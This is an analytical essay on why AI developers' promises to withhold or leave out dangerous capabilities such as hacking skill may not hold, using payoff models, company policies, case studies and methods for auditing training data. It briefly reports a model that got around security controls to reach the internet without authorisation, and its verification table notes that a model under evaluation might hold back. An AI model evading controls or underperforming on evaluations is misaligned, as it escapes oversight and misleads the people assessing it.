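*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes the problem that commitment solves. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, so the government announces that it won't build dams to protect any. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are there, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood. So they build there anyway, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan when the time comes to carry it out. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem.

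### The argument and a payoff table

Applied to dangerous capabilities, the argument has five steps:

1. A developer has trained a capability and plans to withhold it.
2. If a rival releases the same capability, release becomes more attractive. The developer is losing customers, and its own release would add less harm than before.
3. Rivals and the developer's own staff can see this coming.
4. They therefore discount the promise to withhold, which gives a rival a reason to release first.
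5. A developer that lacks the capability can't give in at once, so its restraint doesn't depend on anyone trusting it.

A small game with invented numbers shows how this could work. Developers A and B each decide whether to release a capability, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
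| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if neither releases. The worst result for either is to hold back while the other releases.

When both have the capability, each does best by copying the other, so the game has two stable outcomes: both withhold or both release. B has to guess what A will do. If B thinks A will keep its promise with probability *q*, then:

B's payoff from withholding = 6q

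B's payoff from releasing = 5q + 2(1 − q)

B does better by withholding only if *q* is above two-thirds. If B thinks A is equally likely to keep or break its promise, B expects 3 from withholding and 3.5 from releasing, so it releases. A expects this and releases too, and each gets 2.

Now suppose A has left the capability out and B knows it, so the bottom row no longer applies. B gets 6 by withholding and 5 by releasing, so it withholds, and each gets 6. A gets 4 more than it would if both released, because it no longer has the option to release.

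This depends on B preferring that nobody releases. Suppose that being the only one to release earned 8 instead of 5. B would then release whatever it expected A to do. If both had the capability, both would release and get 2. If A had never trained it, B would get 8 and A would get 0. Being unable to release therefore helps A if B would release out of fear, but leaves A worse off if B would release for gain.

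### Whether developers would yield

The companies' written policies give the second step some support. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards that a model with dangerous capabilities needs. It also covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets three conditions:

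- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. A rival's conduct can also affect a decision without the clause, because the internal group that reviews OpenAI's safeguards considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

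PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge in February. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

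Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

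Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when, according to the argument, a developer will give in. Anthropic still requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that others already pose. Version 3.1 added that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit. None of the main changes that Anthropic (2026) lists up to version 3.3, in May, concerns competitors.

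The policy is firmer about some dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, and that it expects to achieve its own plans regardless of what other companies do. The second step is therefore more convincing for highly capable models than for help with weapons.

A policy that lets a company yield also doesn't show that it will. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its safety requirements slow its releases. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for months. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

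These cases show that developers will give up something to hold a model back. They're weaker evidence of what developers will do after a rival catches up, since Anthropic was still ahead. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

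### Whether anyone discounts the promises

Some outsiders doubt AI developers' voluntary commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 blog post, said the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In June 2026, Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one rival never would.

Readers disagreed about how binding Anthropic's old policy had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change from within the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The old text said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy objected that the policy had read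 as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. Both could be right, but a promise that its author can rewrite is much weaker than Schelling's bet, which the buyer couldn't cancel.

A strict promise can also distort what a company reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives this as another reason Anthropic changed its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Leaving a capability out of training reduces this incentive because the developer expects to have nothing to declare, but the incentive returns if the capability appears anyway.

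It is less clear that rivals act on their doubts. These commentators don't run competing companies, and their scepticism doesn't show that anyone released a model early because of it. The companies' own proposals are better evidence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits that they wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only a law can ensure wide compliance. Shared commitments and laws would be less necessary if developers fully trusted each other's voluntary restraint.

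The proposals also point to another form of commitment, a law binding developers that have the capability, as a building ban would bind people on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. Developers could then keep using the capability for permitted work but would still have to guard it.

### How long a missing capability binds

A developer that has left a capability out can't yield immediately, but it may be able to soon. With small models, restoring missing knowledge can take less than a day. If a developer could do the same with a leading model in a week, its restraint would bind it for only that week, and the bottom row of the payoff table would return before most rivals had finished preparing a release. Leaving out a skill that needs months of reinforcement learning would bind the developer for longer, though nobody has measured how long.

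For commitment, the time it takes to restore a capability matters more than the money it costs. A large company can easily spend a few million dollars to answer a rival, but it would still have to wait months for the capability. The company could lengthen the delay by deleting the documents it filtered out and never building the practice tasks that teach the skill. Deleting the documents would achieve little if anyone can download them again.

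None of the company's other models can have the capability either. After leaving hacking tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, Anthropic could still release hacking capability through Mythos 5. Opus 5 turned out to be good at hacking anyway, so even a company with no other model might have been able to release that capability.

A rival must also know that the capability is missing. Suppose A has left it out, but B doesn't know this and still thinks A is as likely to release as not. B releases and A can't, so A gets 0. If A had trained the capability, it could have released it too and got 2. In this game, then, leaving a capability out can be worse than having it if B doesn't know about the omission or doesn't believe it.

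### Matching a rival's release as a deterrent

A developer that has the capability may be able to restrain a rival that can't be reassured. The rival might hold back because it expects the developer to respond to any release with one of its own.

Take the version of the game in which releasing alone earns 8, but let it continue month after month. If B releases, it earns 8 for as long as A has no answer. A then releases too, and both earn 2 a month from then on. If neither had released, B would have earned 6 every month. Let *w* be the probability that the contest lasts another month, and *m* the number of months A needs to respond. B does better by waiting if:

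w^m > 1/3

If A already has the capability and responds after one month, B waits as long as *w* is above 33%. If A left it out of training and needs six months to restore and release it, B waits only if *w* is above about 83%. If A can never restore it, B has no reason in the game to wait.

Slow restoration therefore makes a developer's commitment to withhold a capability more credible, but it also makes the developer less able to deter a rival from releasing one. The temptation to follow a rival makes a promise to withhold hard to believe, though it also lends credibility to a threat to match the rival's release. A developer should prefer being unable to release if its rival mainly fears being left behind, and being ready to respond if its rival mainly wants to get ahead.

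The threat has serious weaknesses, however. To carry it out, a developer would have to release something it considers dangerous after someone else had made the world less safe. Its staff might refuse, or a government might step in, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A careful developer's threat may therefore be the hardest to believe. The threat also works by reducing the rival's profits, which would matter little to a group that publishes weights for reasons other than profit.

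OpenAI's clause is close to a published threat of this kind, because in it OpenAI warns rivals that a careless release could lead it to loosen its own safeguards. But OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to avoid any meaningful increase in overall risk. A rival that believes those promises would expect little more than somewhat stiffer competition.

### What a race does to caution

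The payoff table has only two developers, and neither knows how far ahead the other is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied both conditions in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a model of several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a skill level, drawn at random from a fixed range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

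Suppose every team knows every other team's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up accepts defeat if *s* is no more than *d* ÷ *e*, so:

leader's safety = d ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

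A leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1. In the second case, the chance of disaster is 80%.

In the next table, enmity is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With *n* teams, the average skill gap between the top two is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). If the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, each settles on a safety level of 1 ÷ *n*.

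| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any skill level | Average chance of disaster if all teams know every skill level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader is usually closer to being overtaken. The race is also more dangerous on average when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is just behind can win by cutting a few precautions, and the leader has to cut its own in response. But with two teams, a leader that knows it is more than 0.5 ahead takes more care than it would if it didn't know.

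This complicates the case for making restraint visible. A developer that has left a capability out gains by showing rivals that it can't release, just as Schelling's buyer gains by showing the seller his bet. But rivals that learn they are level with each other may cut their precautions. Developers should therefore be more willing to reveal that they lack a capability than how close they are to having it. Pachocki's proposal involves shared measurements of progress, but it combines them with a limit that developers agree not to cross. The model doesn't include such a limit.

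A single developer's restraint does little to reduce the risk of disaster when several others are still racing. If one of two teams visibly drops out, the other can take every precaution, but if one of five does, the average chance of disaster falls only from 83% to 80%, assuming the teams know each other's skill.

The model also assumes that there is one winner, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that all teams fear disaster equally. The last assumption leaves out a common objection to unilateral restraint, that a careless developer may win if a careful one holds back. Suppose the runner-up takes no precautions at all. A careful leader that is 0.2 ahead can still win with a safety level just under 0.2, which leaves about an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader drops out, the careless team wins and disaster is certain.

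Anthropic makes a version of this objection in its policy, warning that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is stronger against pausing all development than against leaving out one capability. A company can leave hacking tasks out of training and still sell a strong general model, which pays for its research and keeps it near the frontier. But the company would have less to offer defenders who need to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. If a careless rival released the missing capability, the company would have to rely on other companies' models to help those defenders.

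## What a rival's release does to each kind of restraint

When a company releases a dangerous capability that other developers have held back, the release can undercut their restraint in two ways. Their restraint may protect the world less, because attackers can get the capability elsewhere, or they may give up and release the capability themselves. Either can happen without the other, since a developer might keep holding back long after its restraint has stopped protecting anyone, or give up while it was still doing some good.

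### Less protection and giving up

When a rival releases a model with the same capability, both kinds of restraint protect less, and by the same amount. If an attacker can download a model that writes exploits, it makes no difference to them whether Anthropic left hacking out of its own model's training or used a classifier to block it.

If anyone can download an equally capable rival model, thieves have less reason to steal the developer's, so keeping a withheld capability becomes less risky. Adding a capability that was left out of training probably becomes easier too, because the developer can use the rival's model to produce training examples.

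After a rival releases a capability, a developer that has been withholding it could release it too within days, because it only has to change its access rules. A developer that never trained the capability would have to train it first.

Suppose a rival's release costs a developer 10 million dollars a day in lost business until the developer offers the same capability. The developer loses 70 million dollars if it responds in 7 days and 900 million if it needs 90 days to restore the capability.

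Leaving the capability out therefore makes the restraint last 83 days longer after the rival's release, even if every manager wants to drop it. But a developer that foresees this has to count the extra loss of 830 million dollars when it decides what to train. If it thinks such a release has a 30% chance, the expected extra loss is 249 million dollars, before it pays for any training. In the simple model of option value, this loss is part of the restoration cost, *R*. So the more likely a rival is to release, the stronger the financial case for training the capability and withholding it.

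The example assumes the loss is the same every day. A company would lose more if the customers who left never came back. It might lose very little if its customers mostly want help with ordinary programming and don't care whether the model can write exploits.

### GPT-2 and LaMDA

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. thezvi calls this a general precaution by a company that didn't know what effect text on demand would have. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November.

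The copy clearly reduced the protection, because anyone could download a model of that size for those last 75 days. It's less clear that the copy made OpenAI stop withholding its own model, since the company had been releasing larger versions all year and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Google's case is better evidence of a rival forcing a release. Google introduced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, but by late 2022 it had let the public try only a few narrow demonstrations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

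Google took 111 days to respond to ChatGPT with LaMDA, a model it had already trained. It still had to make the model cheap enough to run and test it with users, so a withheld model isn't necessarily ready to release. However, this case is weak evidence of how a company would treat a weapons capability, because Google was mainly worried that wrong or offensive answers would damage its reputation.

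### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Two days later, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a cybersecurity product for its own selected partners, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story. OpenAI soon introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for defenders. This did little to undercut Anthropic's restriction, because OpenAI also restricted who could use the capability.

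OpenAI posed a bigger challenge when it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3, while no model before Mythos had finished it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

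A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck, and later evidence suggests that the two models were further apart than they first seemed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received in April. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In AISI's tests, the April version completed another simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

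Epoch AI also combined about fifteen tests into a single index that mostly measures how well models write exploits. On this index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, but the best guess is that GPT-5.5 was still several months behind the April version at writing exploits. The gap in finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge, because Epoch AI found no public test hard enough to separate the best models.

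OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where it could refuse or screen requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classes GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as closed models, and urges defenders to act before similar capabilities become available "without the same safeguards". Because of these safeguards, the test scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from GPT-5.5, though they don't show by how much.

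GPT-5.5's safeguards or its weaker exploits could explain why its launch didn't cause a disaster. The launch therefore doesn't show that Mythos couldn't be very dangerous, as some sceptics argued it did.

Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June, 47 days after GPT-5.5. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June because it needed stronger cyber safeguards. OpenAI may therefore not have forced the release.

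The release partly supports him, since Fable 5 came with the new classifiers. If Anthropic had only wanted to match GPT-5.5, it could have released something sooner with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to hurry. *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, an opinion piece published in Mint in May, described the company as racing to get Mythos ready for the market.

Some of the delay may have had nothing to do with safety. iPress notes that Mythos was large and expensive to run when Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand. Restricting access also made it harder for Chinese companies to distil the model. More computing power or better protection against distillation could therefore also have helped make a general release possible.

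The safeguards probably determined what Anthropic could release, and competition may have affected how fast it built them. The public evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.5 made Anthropic release a capability it would otherwise have withheld. The classifiers kept most of the hacking skill from customers, who got the rest of the model. A developer that can separate a dangerous capability from a useful product can respond to a rival's release while keeping most of its restraint.

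### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known case of a developer changing its mind about a capability it left out is Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI, a British company, released it on 24 November 2022 after using a classifier to remove explicit images from the training data. The filter discarded any image that the classifier rated as more than 10% likely to be unsafe, which included many ordinary pictures of people.

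Users complained that version 2.0 was bad at drawing people. On 7 December, 13 days after releasing it, Stability released version 2.1, which it had fine-tuned on less strictly filtered data. The new filter removed only images that the classifier rated at least 98% likely to be adult content, up from a threshold of 10%. Stability said that it was still removing adult content, but with fewer false alarms.

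This is an imperfect test because no rival had released a new model in those 13 days, and Stability loosened its filter without trying to restore explicit images. But earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, trained with much less filtering, were already available to download. Users who disliked 2.0 could keep using them, so Stability was in effect competing with its own older models. The filter could do little to limit explicit images when people could already make them with version 1.5.

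| Model held back | Kind of restraint | Competing release | Developer's next move | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Withholding | Outside copy, 22 August 2019 | Full release, 5 November 2019 | 75 |
| LaMDA | Withholding | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Bard opened to the public, 21 March 2023 | 111 |
| Mythos Preview | Withholding | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Fable 5, with hacking still restricted, 9 June 2026 | 47 |
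| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Leaving out | Older versions, already public | Version 2.1, 7 December 2022 | 13, counted from the release of 2.0 |

These dates don't fit the timing example neatly. None of the three companies that were withholding a model released it within a week of a rival, and the quickest change came from a company that had left something out of its training data. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but Stability's shows that a developer can restore what it left out quickly when it still has the data and only needs to fine-tune a fairly small model. The example's 90 days would fit a skill that takes long reinforcement learning better than a subject filtered out of the data.

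### How long before anyone can download it

A closed rival such as OpenAI can still screen requests and close accounts, so restraint loses much more of its value when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough estimate of how long either kind of restraint can protect the public.

Epoch AI separately estimated in 2026 that the lag was about four months across capabilities in general. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. By another measure, it was level with Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The lag in hacking was therefore four to seven months, depending on the test.

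The lag also seems to be shorter for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. GLM-5.2 came out on 13 June, just over two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that it detected vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos in targeted tests. But the gap in exploitation was still wide in July, when British and American government institutes tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 didn't manage the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

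Z.ai narrowed that gap with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, the opposite of Anthropic's approach with Opus 5. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a test of exploits for Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

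Z.ai also tried withholding, but only briefly. It announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed publishing the weights and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. By 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described GLM-5.3 as a released model without meaningful safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in publicizing a competitor's weaknesses, but the US government had also published an assessment of the model's hacking capabilities on 17 September.

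Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company announced it on 7 April. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skill at exploits, was available by 29 September, at most about seven months after Anthropic first used its own model and less than six months after the announcement. If Anthropic had never trained the capability, attackers could still have got it from GLM-5.3 at about the same time.

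If one leading American company had never trained its model to hack, GLM-5.3's hacking ability might have arrived somewhat later, because rivals can see from a leading model what is possible and may be able to distil it. But Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to hack, and OpenAI had similar capabilities by April, so the company's restraint would probably have made only a modest difference.

GLM-5.3 also caught up with an old model. By August, Anthropic had Mythos 5, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports was well ahead. On the same set of Chrome vulnerabilities, with credit for partial progress, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. In another test with a six-hour limit, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 130. A lag of about half a year therefore limits how long a developer can protect the public from any one level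 of skill, but by the time that protection ends, the developer may have a more dangerous model to hold back.

### What protection is left

When a rival shares a capability only with vetted partners, most attackers still can't get it. If the rival sells it with safeguards, attackers have to defeat those safeguards, and another developer's restraint still leaves them with one less product to attack. Because attackers only need to find one safeguard that fails, each additional product gives them more chances to succeed.

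Publishing the weights removes most of these obstacles. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but this resistance helps little once attackers run the model on their own machines. The model's size is still a small barrier. Its 744 billion parameters are far too many for a home computer, though an attacker could rent suitable machines.

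Even then, the developer's restraint can protect against whatever its model does better than the rival's. After GLM-5.3, withholding a skill at the level of Mythos Preview achieved much less, but withholding the additional skill of Mythos 5 still denied attackers something they couldn't download. A release also undermines restraint only on the capabilities it includes. If hacking skill became freely available, a company would have no reason to loosen its safeguards on biological weapons unless the released model was equally capable in that area. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, but this doesn't show how much GLM-5.2's answers would help.

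A delay can also do lasting good if defenders use it. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations using Mythos Preview recorded publicly. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. One partner, Palo Alto Networks, said leading models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

Some of the increase probably came from spending more on the search, since Anthropic had given its partners usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. A head start seems to help most with software that nobody has examined closely.

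How much a head start helps also depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws they find. Suppose they learn of every flaw on the first day and take 90 days on average to fix one, with an equal chance of a fix each day. They would have fixed about 16% after 16 days, when GPT-5.5 came out, and about 86% after 175 days, when Anthropic reported on GLM-5.3. The 90-day average is invented, but the example shows why it matters which rival is taken to have ended the head start. If GPT-5.5's safeguards kept most attackers out, defenders had nearly six months. Yet Anthropic's public ledger recorded fixes for fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities found, so defenders may have wasted much of that time.

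The rival's release can also help defenders. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. Organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI had never approved could now search their own software with a capable model, though they would still have to act before attackers who had the same model.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

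On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed pretraining its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. The release pause applied to models after Fable 5.2, which had come out earlier that month. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that this pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. The company may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

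StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the essay's reasons for the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment (how reliably a model's behaviour fits what people intend and value) than it had at the time. The delay was mainly for improving alignment and protecting the weights.

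In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He also believes that companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

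The essay estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up an eighth to a quarter. Anthropic may lose less because it is continuing smaller-scale research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects that research to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay".

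The release pause is a form of withholding, and Anthropic could end it quickly if a rival released something better. The stated condition for ending it concerns Anthropic's own safeguards, not what competitors do, but the company itself decides when those safeguards are good enough. The training delay is harder to reverse. If a rival released a much stronger model in December, Anthropic could start pretraining at once, but it would still have to finish and test the model before customers could use it. But the delay doesn't exclude any particular capability, so once training begins, the model may learn everything it would have learned in November.

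Both measures have a commercial cost, and Scripps News quotes Amodei calling them "costly delays". Yet Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but they could have pushed up the price. Investors may also have already known about the training delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable account, claims that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus.

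*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A company gives up less by slowing down when a main rival has recently slowed down too, so we can't tell from Anthropic's delay what it would do if every competitor were moving at full speed.

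Some readers doubted that the delay was much of a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the delay post-training them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone would expose the company if it used the delay as cover for racing ahead. A third pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers away from building more capable models. Nolan reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, several of them senior leaders, to safety and security work. That seems a large change to make just to disguise a normal break between training runs. January will be a better test, especially if a rival has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic's security still falls short of its new standard.

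## Which kind of restraint an outsider can check

Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to end the release pause, so outsiders largely have to trust it. Whether they can check a developer's restraint for themselves depends on which of four claims the developer is making:

1. It excluded certain data from training.
2. Its model can't do the dangerous task.
3. It doesn't offer the capability to the public.
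4. Its own staff don't use the capability.

A developer that leaves a capability out of training usually claims that it excluded the data, that the model can't do the task, or both. A developer that withholds a capability claims only that the public can't use it, unless it also promises to keep its own staff from using it.

| Claim | Who can check it | Access needed | How a false claim could pass |
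|---|---|---|---|
| The developer excluded the data | An auditor the developer trusts with its secrets | Training data, code, saved snapshots and hardware to repeat parts of the training | The developer hides a small amount of extra data, or trains the model further after the audit |
| The model can't do the task | An invited evaluator, or anyone if the weights are public | The model without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it | The evaluator uses weak methods, the model holds back, or the developer supplies a different version |
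| The public can't get the capability | Anyone with an account | Ordinary customer access, used repeatedly | The developer changes the rules between checks, or treats the tester's account differently |
| Staff don't use the capability | An evaluator inside the company | Usage logs, private interviews and a full list of models | The developer leaves a model or a computer system out of the logs |

### Checking the training record

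A developer can show an auditor a list of its training data, but the list might be false. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how an auditor could compare the list with the finished weights. Their method has six steps:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a short digital fingerprint of every document and combines the fingerprints with a random number. The result determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the documents.
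2. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals, as developers already do.
3. Afterwards, it gives the auditor the data, the code and the snapshots.
4. The auditor recalculates the starting weights and the order. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a cleaner set of documents that fits the same weights.
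5. The auditor samples documents from each stretch of training and measures how well the snapshots predict them. A model is slightly better at predicting text that it has just trained on, so the improvement should show up in the next snapshot. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped those documents or made up the snapshot.
6. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between snapshots, repeats any suspicious stretch of training, and compares the results.

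If the auditor samples 1% of the data, the new checks take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and divided the run into 18 stretches, so repeating one stretch as a further check would add about 5.6%.

A developer that says it filtered out virology might still have secretly trained on virology papers. An auditor can't use the prediction test to find documents it doesn't have. The auditor could test well-known virology papers, but would miss any it didn't think to try.

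Measuring how far the weights moved works better. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single stretch of training, the weights moved suspiciously far, and repeating the stretch confirmed the suspicion. The method detected an extra 50% of the same kind of text, and an extra 5% when the added data was computer code. But they acknowledge that it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches.

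A developer may need only a modest amount of hidden data to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested in this experiment was 5% of one stretch out of 18, or about 0.28% of the whole run, a share five times as large. The comparison is rough because the models were very different, but it suggests that an auditor could miss enough data to restore the knowledge.

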